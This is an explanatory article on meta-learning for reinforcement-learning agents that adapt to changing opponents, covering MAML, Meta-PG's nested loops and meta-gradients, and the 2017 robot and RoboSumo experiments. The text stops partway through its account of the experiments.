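# Meta-learning for adapting to changing opponents

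## Why a changing opponent is hard to learn against

Meta-learning for changing opponents is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It applies to agents that share an environment with others, such as robots on a soccer field or guards patrolling a wildlife reserve. The other agents may change their behaviour after a few encounters, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning usually needs many thousands to find a good response. In meta-learning, most of the training therefore happens before the agent meets its opponents, and the goal is to make it adapt quickly. Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, posed the problem with pairs of simulated sumo wrestlers that meet for many rounds and may both change their behaviour between rounds. "Opponent"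 here means any other agent in the environment, friendly or hostile, as it does in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* by Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017).

### Reinforcement learning in brief

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network that takes the state of the environment as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. The network's adjustable parameters determine how it maps states to probabilities. The agent acts in episodes, each of which begins in some starting state and ends after a number of steps. In a game, an episode is typically one match.

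The return is the sum of the rewards from each step of an episode. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

One common way to find a policy with a high expected return is the policy gradient. The agent plays some episodes with its current policy, and the algorithm estimates the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the expected return. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard expression for that direction as the expected value of G · ∇ log π(a|s), where G is the return and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Actions that preceded a high return become more probable, and the higher the return, the larger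 the increase. The agent then plays again with the new parameters.

The method is general but slow. The return of a single episode depends heavily on chance, so each estimate is noisy and each step must be small. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) gives the toy example of an agent that has to walk to an unknown point on a circle around it. A standard algorithm trained from scratch on one such point may need hundreds of thousands of interactions.

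### What changes when the opponent learns

Slow learning would be tolerable if the environment did not change. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same distribution of outcomes. The usual proofs that an algorithm will reach the best policy depend on this assumption.

A fixed opponent does not violate the assumption that the environment is stationary. The outcome of the agent's action also depends on what the opponent does, but if the opponent's action probabilities stay the same, the agent can treat them as part of the environment. Once the opponent learns, the average outcome of an action shifts even though the rules of the game have not changed. The environment is now nonstationary from the agent's perspective, and the agent's stored experience reflects how the opponent used to play.

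When both sides learn, each must adapt to an opponent that keeps changing. Papoudakis and colleagues illustrate this with repeated rock-paper-scissors. One agent shows a preference for paper, the second learns to favour scissors, the first reacts to the scissors, and the process may go on without end. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual failure as a constant lag, in which the agent's policy suits its opponents as they were a little while ago. The problem is worse in experiments where agents play fewer or shorter episodes between updates, because the environment then changes faster relative to the evidence the agent can collect.

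How an opponent changes matters as much as how fast. Three cases need separate treatment, though a real match may mix them.

The opponent may learn gradually, changing its policy only slightly from one game to the next. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues define slow adaptation by a bound on the distance between successive policies. Old experience then becomes less useful little by little. The drift may also be predictable, since a learning opponent tends to move towards whatever would have won the last few games.

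The opponent may instead switch between fixed strategies, as a robot soccer team does when it changes from one prepared formation to another. These changes are abrupt, so there is no limit on how much the strategy can change from one game to the next. But what the agent has learned about an earlier strategy remains useful, because the opponent may return to it.

A new opponent may also replace the old one. What the agent learned about the old opponent may then be useless, and it can rely only on what it knows about opponents in general. The problem is harder still when agents enter and leave, because their number also changes. Papoudakis and colleagues noted in 2019 that none of the techniques in their survey had been tested in such a setting.

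Whether an opponent drifts or switches also affects how to measure change. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) uses two measures, the overall variation of the opponent's policy and the number of times it switches. The overall variation can grow in proportion to the length of play even if the opponent switches only once, which is intuitively an easy case, so the algorithm adapts to both measures. In experiments, the critical period is right after a change. For example, *Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) has opponents change identity every 200 rounds, with some extra random switches, and compares the learner's payoff in the first 100 rounds after each switch with that of an ideal reply.

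### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

The ideal reply to an opponent is the best response, the policy that earns the most on average against that particular opponent's policy. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. An agent that always plays paper beats rock (+0.50), draws with paper and loses to scissors (−0.25), for an average of +0.25 a round. Always playing rock would average 0 and always playing scissors −0.25, so always playing paper is the best response.

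Now the opponent moves its extra weight from rock to scissors. The same always-paper policy loses 0.25 a round, and the best response is rock.

| Agent's policy | Opponent favours rock | Opponent favours scissors | Worst possible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +0.25 | −1 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| Equal mixing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with equal probability earns 0 on average against any opponent. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing only its own policy. A set of policies with this property is a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, playing an equilibrium policy guarantees an average payoff of at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does, and in rock-paper-scissors that value is 0.

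Exploitability measures how far a policy falls below the game's value against the opponent that does best against it. Mixing rock, paper and scissors equally has an exploitability of 0. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, since an opponent that always plays scissors wins every round. Always playing paper is therefore not safe, even though it profits from an opponent that favors rock, and the profit lasts only as long as the opponent keeps that habit.

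Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, collected 43 programs, most of them from tournaments of the early 2000s, and had them play matches of 1,000 rounds. Some of the programs play a fixed sequence, some drift, and some switch to whichever of several strategies is currently the most profitable. Always playing paper lost 613.5 points per match on average, and about 999 against the program that exploited it best. Playing the three moves with equal probability scored 0. The strongest program, Greenberg, earned 288 on average, and no other program in the collection beat it by more than about 4, though an opponent trained to exploit it might do better. The gap between 0 and 288 indicates how many points an agent gives up if it ignores its opponents' mistakes.

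### Why the older answers fall short

The most obvious remedy is tracking, which means continuing ordinary training during play so that the policy adapts as the opponent changes. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that an algorithm which keeps tracking the best solution can outperform any algorithm that settles on one, even on a problem that does not change, and made the same point with computer Go. But tracking needs a lot of experience when the policy is a large neural network. Lanctot and colleagues trained their simplest learners for between 700,000 and a million matches before evaluating them. If the opponent changes after three games, the small, noisy updates from those games will barely move the policy, and the next change makes part of that movement obsolete.

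A second approach is to detect the change. *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) proposed a method that keeps several partial models of the environment, selects the one that best predicts what the agent observes, and creates new ones when needed. This suits an opponent that switches between a few strategies and stays with each for a while, because the agent can reuse an old model instead of relearning it. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the detection step for agents that share a goal.

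Detecting a switch takes time, however, and the rock-paper-scissors example shows roughly how much. Assume the agent knows both of the opponent's strategies exactly and only has to decide which one is in use, starting from even odds. Each scissors doubles the odds of the scissors-heavy strategy, each rock halves them, and paper leaves them unchanged. If the opponent has switched to the scissors-heavy strategy, then on average the agent needs 16 rounds to reach odds of 16 to 1 and loses 4 points if it plays paper in the meantime. These conditions are favourable because the agent has a model of each strategy. If a new opponent uses an unfamiliar strategy, none of the stored models fits, so the agent must build one from scratch, which brings back the problem of tracking.

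Both methods react to a change that has already happened. Playing an equilibrium avoids the race altogether, as equal mixing does in the table: the agent needs no information about the opponent and has nothing to update. The drawback in simple games is the forgone profit. Lanctot and colleagues tested an algorithm that seeks an equilibrium and found the resulting policy hard to exploit, but it earned slightly less than nothing against the 43 programs, weak ones included. (Whether an agent can collect some of the profit and keep the guarantee, so-called safe exploitation, is a question for the theory of guarantees.)

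In complicated games, agents may be unable to find an equilibrium. Al-Shedivat and colleagues consider it hard to find one for their wrestlers, which move continuously in simulated physics and need skilled motor control before they can use any strategy. Many games also have several equilibria. Except in two-player zero-sum games, an agent may do badly if it plays its part of one equilibrium while the others play their parts of another, so the players need a way to coordinate on one. Human players often do not follow equilibrium strategies, as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note from experimental economics.

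### Self-play

If an equilibrium cannot be calculated, we can still try to train a policy that plays well against many opponents. The standard method is self-play, in which a policy trains against copies of itself. Its opponents improve at the same rate as it does, and nobody has to write them by hand. Papoudakis and colleagues trace self-play to TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program that played only against its current version. With this approach, both copies can end up repeating the same moves in every game and exploring little, but the dice in backgammon prevented this. Later systems for Go and simulated locomotion store past versions of the network and choose opponents at random from the current and past versions, so the policy encounters a broader range of play.

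Self-play produces strong policies, but playing well against copies of oneself is not the same as adapting to an opponent. Lanctot and colleagues trained two networks with the same learning algorithm against each other, which is close to self-play, and the best result was about 16 points per match against the 43 programs in the rock-paper-scissors benchmark. The same type of network earned about 220 when it trained directly against those programs. The networks trained against each other probably did worse because an opponent without habits gives a learner no reason to look for them. When the researchers held back ten programs from direct training, the network earned only 120 to 130 against those ten, so a good share of what it had learned was specific to the opponents it had trained against.

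### Meta-learning as two nested loops

Meta-learning starts from the observation that the speed of adaptation can be trained. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) distinguishes ordinary algorithms, which learn a policy, from meta-learning algorithms, which learn all or part of the learning algorithm that produces the policy.

The procedure has an inner and an outer loop. In outline, the training program draws an opponent from a pool, the agent plays a few games against it, and the inner loop uses the record of those games to change the agent's behaviour. The agent then keeps playing, and the program measures how well the changed behaviour does. After a batch of such trials with various opponents, the outer loop adjusts the parameters that the inner loop depends on, so that the next round of adaptation leads to higher returns. Beck and colleagues write the inner loop as φ = f_θ(D), where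 D is the data from the games, φ is the set of adapted policy parameters, and θ is the set of parameters that the outer loop trains.

The outer loop is slow and may take millions of games, all played before deployment. Only the fast inner loop has to run against a new opponent. To test whether meta-training has worked, researchers therefore give the agent new experience to adapt to, then measure its performance on held-out games. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this division as meta-training and meta-testing.

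Meta-learning differs from the more familiar approach of training a good general policy and fine-tuning it later. That approach trains the general policy without regard to the fine-tuning, and a policy that performs well on average may be a poor starting point for quick changes. Meta-learning instead trains for performance after adaptation. The outer loop can train initial parameters that a few gradient steps improve substantially, as in MAML and Meta-PG, its extension to changing opponents. It can also train a network with memory that adapts without changing its parameters, as in RL².

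Designers also have to decide which games count toward the agent's score. Beck and colleagues distinguish problems with a free exploration period, in which early failures don't affect the score, from problems in which every episode counts. The choice affects what the agent learns to do, because free exploration encourages risky experiments that would normally lose points in a match.

According to the same survey, this quick adaptation has two drawbacks. Meta-training requires considerably more data than ordinary training, and the learned algorithm fits its training tasks, so it may generalise less well than a conventional algorithm. When the tasks involve opponents, the training pool determines which kinds of change the agent learns to adapt to quickly. An agent that has met only gradual learners has not been trained to handle sudden switches.

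Standard meta-learning draws each task, such as a new kitchen or maze, independently of the last. An opponent that learns presents a sequence of related tasks, because its policy in the next game depends on its policy in this one. Al-Shedivat and colleagues used that dependence by training the agent on what comes next in the sequence. Kim and colleagues add that the opponent learns from its games with the agent, so the agent's own play helps determine its next task.

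## Learning an update that prepares for the next opponent

Al-Shedivat and colleagues built Meta-PG on the link between successive versions of an opponent. It extends MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a method for independent tasks that *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) had proposed seven months earlier.

### MAML

MAML keeps the ordinary learning rule and trains the parameters from which learning starts. In the inner loop, the agent plays K episodes of a task T with its initial parameters θ. The algorithm computes the loss L_T, which is the negative of the average return, and takes a policy-gradient step:

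φ = θ − α ∇L_T(θ)

Here α is the step size and φ stands for the adapted parameters. Al-Shedivat and colleagues call this step the adaptation update. The outer loop then scores θ by how well φ does in new episodes of the same task, and it looks for the θ that minimises this loss on average over all training tasks:

average over T of L_T(φ) = average over T of L_T(θ − α ∇L_T(θ))

Finn and colleagues compared MAML with ordinary pretraining on simulated robots that had to run in a given direction or at a given speed. The policies that started from MAML's parameters ran well after two or three gradient steps, each using 20 episodes, or 40 for a four-legged robot. In some of the running tasks, pretrained parameters were a worse starting point than random ones.

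Each further gradient step needs new episodes, because the policy gradient at φ is an average over games played with φ, and the games already recorded were played with θ. Collecting new episodes is harmless in a simulator but a problem in a real match.

### From single tasks to pairs

MAML adapts the agent to a task and then scores it on the same task. This is the wrong test against a learning opponent, because the opponent has also changed by the time the agent has adapted.

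Al-Shedivat and colleagues therefore treat each version of the opponent as a task and the succession of versions as a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next element depends only on the current one. One probability distribution, P(T₀), determines the opponent's first version, and another, P(T_{i+1} | T_i), determines how each version gives way to the next. The loss for a pair of consecutive versions is

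L_{i,i+1}(θ) = expected value of L_{T_{i+1}}(φ), where φ = θ − α ∇L_{T_i}(θ)

The agent builds its policy from experience with version i of the opponent, and the loss is measured by playing that policy against version i+1. The outer loop minimises the expected sum of these losses over consecutive pairs in the chain.

The only change from MAML is an index, but it makes the outer loop favour updates that prepare the agent for the next opponent. This works only if games against the current version of the opponent contain some information about the next version, which is the paper's main stated assumption. An opponent that learns gradually satisfies it, one whose next version depends on its last several versions satisfies it only in part, and a new opponent who replaces the old one does not satisfy it. Even a gradual learner can change too fast. In one test, the opponent took between one and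 ten learning steps per training iteration, and the agent ended training with non-negative rewards only when the opponent took four or fewer. The model also leaves out the agent's effect on what the opponent learns, because the chain of opponent versions does not depend on how the agent plays.

### A target that drifts

To illustrate the difference, suppose the agent's policy is a single number θ, the opponent is a target c, and the loss is (θ − c)²/2. The gradient is θ − c, which equals −c at the starting point θ = 0, so a gradient step of size α moves the agent to φ = αc. The target grows by half each round, from 2 to 3 to 4.5.

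Training on single tasks minimises (αc − c)²/2, which is zero at α = 1. Training on pairs minimises (αc − 1.5c)²/2, which is zero at α = 1.5. If the target is 2 now and 3 next, the agent trained on single tasks moves to 2 and has a loss of 0.5 against the next target, while the agent trained on pairs moves to 3 and has zero loss.

| Target now and next | Trained on single tasks (α = 1) | Trained on pairs (α = 1.5) |
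|---|---|---|
| 2, then 3 | lands on 2, loses 0.5 | lands on 3, loses 0 |
| 3, then 4.5 | lands on 3, loses 1.125 | lands on 4.5, loses 0 |
| 2, then 2 again | lands on 2, loses 0 | lands on 3, loses 0.5 |
| 2, then 1 | lands on 2, loses 0.5 | lands on 3, loses 2 |

The current round contains no information about where the target will go next. The outer loop learned a step size that overshoots because the target grew by half in every training pair. If the opponent stops or turns back, as in the last two rows, overshooting gives a worse result than not anticipating at all.

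The starting point θ matters as well as the step size α. The update takes the agent from θ to (1 − α)θ + αc. With α = 1.5, this equals 1.5c for every possible target only if θ = 0. If the agent had started anywhere else, the outer loop would have had to move θ to 0. Meta-PG therefore trains the starting point and the step size together.

### Several steps with learned step sizes

A single gradient step from a handful of noisy games is a crude correction for a neural network, so Meta-PG usually takes several. Starting from φ⁰ = θ, it computes

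φ^m = φ^{m−1} − α_m ∇L_{T_i}(φ^{m−1}) for m = 1, …, M

and the agent meets the next version of the opponent with φ^M. Each step has its own step size α_m, which the outer loop trains along with θ. During training, the agent plays K new episodes against version i before every step, using the policy it has reached so far.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues found that two to five steps tended to work better than one, and they used three in their experiments. The step sizes started at 0.001. The inner gradients tended to explode early in training, so they clipped them to between −0.1 and 0.1. They used the plain policy gradient for the inner steps. For the outer loop they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common variant of the policy gradient that discourages large changes in a single update.

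### How the starting parameters affect the later loss

To improve θ, the outer loop needs the gradient of the pair loss, or meta-gradient. With one inner step it is

∇L_{i,i+1} = expected value of L_{T_{i+1}}(τ_φ) · [ ∇ log π_φ(τ_φ) + Σ_k ∇ log π_θ(τ_k) ]

where τ_φ is an episode against the next version and τ₁ to τ_K are the episodes from which the agent adapted. The log-probability of an episode is the sum of the log-probabilities of the agent's actions in it. This is the ordinary policy gradient with a loss in place of the return, except that θ now enters in two places.

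The expression ∇ log π_φ(τ_φ) accounts for the effect of θ through the update. A small change in θ shifts φ, which determines how the agent plays against the next version of the opponent. Computing this term requires differentiating the update, which already contains a gradient, so the result includes second derivatives.

The starting policy also affects which games the agent learns from, and the sum Σ_k ∇ log π_θ(τ_k) accounts for this effect. If a set of early games led to a low loss against the next opponent, this term makes the actions in those games more probable, even if the agent lost them. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that favours scissors, a starting policy that almost always plays paper collects hardly any evidence about rock, because the policy gradient learns only from the moves the agent made. The term pushes such a policy towards trying all three moves. With several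 inner steps, each intermediate policy collects its own games, and the full gradient has one such sum for each of them.

The original MAML left out the data term. The drifting target does not need it, because its gradient is exact and requires no games. In *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) derived the same correction for independent tasks. They called the result E-MAML because they expected it to encourage exploration, but said this interpretation remained an open question.

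The main test was Krazy World, a grid in which the agent must learn which tile colours give rewards, block the way or kill it. These rules change with each task. On 64 held-out worlds, E-MAML improved faster than MAML, though MAML eventually reached a comparable score. E-MAML also did better than MAML in a set of mazes, but agents with memory beat both. These results suggest that the data term mainly speeds up training, at least in tasks with a single agent.

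The term also adds noise because it multiplies every action in all K early episodes by the same later loss, giving useful and irrelevant actions equal credit. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an analysis by Rothfuss and colleagues, who found that the original MAML did not learn a good exploration strategy and that E-MAML did better but did not assign credit well to individual actions. Their method, ProMP, accounts for the order of actions and rewards and uses a lower-variance estimate.

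*Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) compared several of these methods on a task where the agent pushes a ball into the correct corner of a room after three adaptation steps. MAML and E-MAML learned quickly at first but then became unstable. ProMP and a simplified MAML without second derivatives had less variance but more bias, and both finished slightly below the paper's proposed estimator. An unbiased meta-gradient is therefore not necessarily the best for training.

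### Training and execution

Al-Shedivat and colleagues use one algorithm for training and a slightly different one for play. Training repeats four steps until the parameters settle:

1. Draw a batch of pairs of consecutive opponents. A stored sequence of versions supplies every neighbouring pair in it.
2. For each pair, play K episodes against the earlier version with π_θ and compute φ. If there are several inner steps, play K more episodes before each of the later ones.
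3. Play the later version with π_φ and record the loss.
4. Estimate the gradient of the pair loss and move against it: θ ← θ − β ∇_θ L and α ← α − β ∇_α L, where β is the outer learning rate.

The published pseudocode prints a plus sign in the last step. Since L is a loss, the step has to be a descent.

In play, θ and the step sizes no longer change:

1. Begin with φ = θ.
2. Play the current opponent with π_φ and store the episodes.
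3. Compute a new φ from the stored episodes, starting again from θ and using the trained step sizes.
4. Meet the next version of the opponent with the new φ and return to step 2.

During training, the agent can return to any stored version of the opponent and play extra games with whichever policy the update requires. A real opponent will have changed by then, so the agent gets only one set of games against each version, and it plays them with its current φ to try to win. But the update requires the gradient at θ, which is an average over games played with θ.

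Importance weights correct for this mismatch. For a single inner step the update becomes

φ_i = θ − α · (1/K) Σ_k [ π_θ(τ_k) / π_{φ_{i−1}}(τ_k) ] ∇L_{T_{i−1}}(τ_k)

Suppose θ plays rock with probability 0.2 and the current policy plays it with probability 0.6. Rock then appears three times as often in the data as it would under θ, and a weight of one third corrects for this. For a whole episode, the weight is the product of these ratios over all of the agent's actions. The probabilities of the opponent's actions and the game's transitions cancel because they are the same in the numerator and denominator. With several inner steps, each step needs its own weights.

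These products can become extreme in long episodes, and a sumo match in the 2017 experiments lasts up to 500 steps. If every action in a 500-step match were 1% more probable under θ than under the current policy, the episode's weight would be 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, and it could outweigh all the others. To reduce the variance, the researchers kept up to 75 sumo episodes in a buffer and reused them for each update. At three episodes per round, that buffer reaches back 25 rounds. Importance weights correct for changes in the agent's own policy but not for changes in the opponent's, so the older episodes may reflect how the opponent used to play.

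The agent restarts from θ at every update, even though it has just found a better policy. The reported reason is that optimising a chain of updates from each φ to the next made training unstable and often caused it to diverge. The drifting target suggests another reason. After the first update, the agent and the target are both at 3, so the gradient is zero. An update from there leaves the agent at 3 whatever the step size, and it loses 1.125 when the target moves to 4.5. From θ = 0 the gradient is −3, and a step size of 1.5 takes the agent to 4.5. The gradient at a fixed starting point measures where the opponent is now, whereas the gradient at the current policy, which tracking uses, only measures how far that policy is from ideal.

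### Looking only one step ahead

The restart also limits what the outer loop can optimise. Its objective adds up losses over pairs, but no gradient passes from one update to the next. The paper compares this to truncating backpropagation through time, the standard way to train networks on sequences, after a single step. Suppose an unusual opening would make the agent lose the next round but reveal a habit of the opponent's that it could exploit in the following ten. Meta-PG gives the opening no credit for those later rounds. The paper proposes, as a possible extension, updates that use the full history of the interaction.

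The same trade-off appears on a larger scale in later research on meta-gradients. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers usually cut the inner learning process short because gradients through long sequences of updates explode or vanish. This introduces bias because the outer loop then optimises for the short run.

Evolution strategies avoid the problem. They add random noise to the outer parameters, run the learning process with each noisy copy, and move the parameters towards the copies that ended with the highest return. No derivative has to pass through the updates, so the calculation still works when the chain of updates is long. Goldie and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Jackson and colleagues, in which evolution often found better learning algorithms than meta-gradients did. However, evolution strategies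 need a lot of computation, because every noisy copy needs its own learning run. Meta-learning experiments in general can take thousands of months of computing time on specialised chips.

Goldie and colleagues studied learned optimisers and update rules for ordinary reinforcement learning, so their results don't establish how much Meta-PG would gain from a longer horizon.

### The cost of second derivatives

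According to Al-Shedivat and colleagues, second derivatives slowed training by an order of magnitude compared with their baselines. The reason lies in the chain rule. If φ = θ − α∇L(θ), then the derivative of φ with respect to θ is I − αH, where I is the identity matrix and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the inner loss. With M inner steps, the gradient through the updates is a product:

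(I − α₁H₀)(I − α₂H₁) … (I − α_M H_{M−1}) g

Here g is the gradient of the final loss at the adapted parameters. For a network with 10,000 parameters, each Hessian has 100 million entries, so programs compute only its product with a vector and never build the full matrix. *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Mountain and colleagues, 2026) shows that the time and memory for this calculation grow in proportion to the number of inner steps.

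The simplest remedy is to set every H to zero, which leaves only g. Finn and colleagues tried this first-order version on an image-recognition benchmark where the network sees one example of each class. It reached 48.1% accuracy, compared with 48.7% with second derivatives, and made the network computation about a third faster. With five examples per class, the difference in accuracy was negligible. They suspected that common networks are nearly linear over short distances, so their second derivatives are mostly close to zero.

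The drifting target shows when the first-order shortcut fails. Its Hessian is 1, so at α = 1.5 the true factor is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the first-order version replaces it with 1, which has the wrong sign. From a start at θ = 1, with the target moving from 2 to 3, the agent lands on 2.5. The true gradient then moves the start towards 0, the best start, while the first-order gradient pushes it further away. At a step size of 0.1 the factor would be 0.9, and the shortcut would do little harm. (Training the step size of a single update takes no second derivatives.) The first-order version is therefore least trustworthy for updates that make large, anticipating jumps.

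The worst-case error bounds in Zhang and colleagues also grow with larger steps, stronger curvature and more steps. With five inner steps and a fixed training budget, the first-order version finished between 1.3 and 3.5 percentage points below full MAML on four image tasks. Their alternative multiplies out the product above and keeps only the terms with few Hessians, which a graphics processor can compute in parallel. The form that needs the least computation beyond first order came within 0.6 to 1.9 points of full MAML. The reported spread on each figure is between half a point and one point, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

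Other researchers keep the exact Hessians for the last few inner steps and ignore the rest. *DRILL* (2026), a paper on training models of an agent's environment, compared this truncation with the exact gradient of a 20-step inner loop. On ten robot manipulation tasks, a depth of two steps gave a cosine similarity of 0.71 between the estimated and exact gradients, an angle of about 45 degrees. Greater depth raised the similarity by less than 0.07 while the running time grew linearly, so *DRILL* uses two steps. *PERK* (2025) uses truncation to fit the meta-training of language models into memory, which makes the gradients slightly less accurate.

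*Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) also reduces the memory and time needed to compute the exact gradient. Because a Hessian is symmetric, a program can calculate its product with a vector in a different order and store far fewer intermediate results. In tests with language models of 57 to 306 million parameters, the working memory for these results fell by about 75% in four out of five configurations and by more than 90% in the best ones. The running time fell by 12% in the median case and 25% at most. If the 25% reduction carried over to Meta-PG, a tenfold slowdown would shrink to 7.5-fold. Memory is thus much less of an obstacle than it was in 2017, but exact meta-gradients are still slow to compute.

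*Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) comes closer to the method Al-Shedivat and colleagues had hoped for, one that uses the loss without differentiating through the update. It treats the log-probabilities of actions as linear in the parameters near their trained starting values, then estimates the outcome of a one-step policy update with a weighted logistic regression. The approximation is good only for small updates, which is again a disadvantage when the agent needs a large update to get ahead of its opponent.

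Computing derivatives more efficiently also doesn't reduce the other large demand of reinforcement learning, which is playing new games for each inner step. The image and language experiments don't need new data at each step because they use fixed datasets.

### The need for dense rewards

Meta-PG adapts by policy gradient, so it can learn from a few games only if their rewards distinguish good actions from bad ones. In the sumo environment, a win is worth 2,000 points, a loss −2,000 and a draw −1,000. If the agent loses all three episodes of a round, every action leads to the same final reward, and the gradient estimate is mostly noise. The wrestlers therefore also received points at each step, for example for moving towards the opponent or pushing against its body. They still received these points during the test matches and could use them to adapt. An agent outside a simulator would need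 similar feedback during play. Al-Shedivat and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to work with sparse rewards and suggested adding auxiliary rewards designed for meta-learning.

*MAME* (2019) changes the inner loop instead. It replaces the reward in MAML's adaptation step with a self-supervised objective, which the agent can compute from its own observations, while the outer loop still optimises the real return. This is meant to make updates faster and more stable when the reward alone gives too little feedback. Against a changing opponent, the error in predicting the opponent's next move would be a natural candidate for this objective, because it is available at every step, even in games the agent loses.

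## What the 2017 experiments found

Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested Meta-PG on two kinds of gradual change. In one experiment, a walking robot slowly loses the use of two legs. In the other, a simulated wrestler faces an opponent that improves from round to round. They compared Meta-PG with a fixed policy, with PPO tracking, and with RL², which adapts through memory.

### A robot that loses two legs

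The robot has six legs and earns a reward proportional to its speed in a fixed direction. In each run, the simulator weakens one pair of legs by multiplying their torques by a factor that falls steadily from 1 in the first episode to 0 in the seventh. By then the two legs no longer respond, so the robot needs a different gait to keep moving.

The robot's six legs make 15 possible pairs. The researchers trained on 12 of them and kept the front, middle and back pairs for testing. They ran each method 50 times on each test pair and reset the robot and its policy after every seven episodes. Each Meta-PG update used the two previous episodes.

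In the first episode, the robot with Meta-PG did worse than the others. It caught up after one or two episodes and was well ahead of them by the sixth and seventh. Tracking never improved on the fixed policy and was sometimes worse. Meta-PG starts slowly because its outer loop scores only the adapted parameters φ, while the robot plays the first episode with the starting parameters θ. A fixed policy is therefore better for tasks that last only one or two episodes.

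The test legs were new to the robot, but the factor fell at the same rate in every training and test run. The outer loop could therefore learn how far ahead to aim, as it did with the target that grew by half each round. The experiment did not include legs that fail suddenly or recover.

### Wrestlers of equal strength

The second experiment took place in RoboSumo, a wrestling environment that Al-Shedivat and colleagues built for this purpose. A wrestler wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring or making the opponent's body touch the ground. Each wrestler is a four-legged Ant, a six-legged Bug or an eight-legged Spider. The Ant's policy receives 120 numbers at each time step and outputs 8 torques, while the Spider's receives 208 and outputs 16. Wrestlers observe the position of the opponent's body but not its velocity or limbs, which they sense only through contact forces.

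When all three bodies had the same mass, the Ant won 25% of its matches against the Bug and 84% against the Spider, and the Bug won 90% against the Spider. The researchers made the weaker bodies heavier until all three win rates were between 50% and 52%. The final masses were 13 for the Ant, 10 for the Bug and 39 for the Spider. They measured this balance with policies that did not adapt.

### Where the opponents came from

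The opponents learned to wrestle by self-play, using a method that Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues published the same month, October 2017, in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. In that paper, simulated ants and humanoids competed in four games, including sumo. When each agent trained only against the latest version of its opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other could not recover. Training was more stable when the program drew opponents at random from older versions.

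Bansal and colleagues then tested how far back in the training history to go when choosing opponents. Ants that trained against opponents from the whole history won 50% of their sumo matches on average, compared with 34% for ants that trained against only the latest version. Humanoids did best when they trained against opponents from the more recent half of the history, winning 63%, compared with 25% for those that trained against only the latest version. Ants and humanoids may differ because an untrained humanoid falls over by itself, so its opponent learns little from it, while even an untrained ant is hard to push out of a small ring.

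OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a summary of the same work, reports that long training also produced agents whose policies countered one specific opponent and failed against new ones. To counter this, the researchers trained several policies in parallel, each against all the others. In sumo, humanoids from such a pool of three clearly beat humanoids that had trained alone. The method made little difference for ants, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that ants from separate training runs behave too much alike. RoboSumo's wrestlers have similar bodies, so a "new" opponent in its tests may have resembled opponents the agents had already faced.

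For RoboSumo, Al-Shedivat and colleagues first trained a pool of opponents by self-play and saved a version of each after every iteration. They then trained agents with each method they were comparing against this pool. At iteration k, the program chose an opponent at random and one of its first k versions, so even a strong opponent sometimes appeared in an early, weaker version. The researchers had also tried training agents against each other at the same time, but some agents faced much harder opponents than others, which made it difficult to isolate the effect of the adaptation method.

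The two projects differed in how long they kept frequent rewards. Bansal and colleagues rewarded their agents for standing and moving, but phased these rewards out over the first 10–15% of training. Sumo agents that kept receiving them learned only to stand and move to the centre of the ring, and they lost by a clear margin to agents whose rewards had been phased out. The RoboSumo wrestlers kept their frequent rewards even during the test, because Meta-PG's inner loop depends on them. Those rewards were better suited to fighting than Bansal's, but an update could still earn a wrestler more points for contact without making it more likely to win.

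### Three episodes per round

To test adaptation, Al-Shedivat and colleagues defined the iterated adaptation game, in which two sides play a match of many rounds and may change their policies between rounds. The side that wins most episodes in a round wins the round, and the side that wins most rounds by a margin of at least 5% wins the match.

In the main test, a match had 100 rounds of three episodes each. There were three opponents, one for each body type, and the agents had met none of them in training. Each opponent started from version 700 of its self-play training and moved on to a later version after every round. It had learned from 90 episodes of self-play between one version and the next, whereas the agent had only three episodes to learn from. (An appendix gives an epoch size of 32,000 episodes and a batch size of 8,000, either of which would make the opponent's advantage far larger,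 though the numbers may refer to time steps.)

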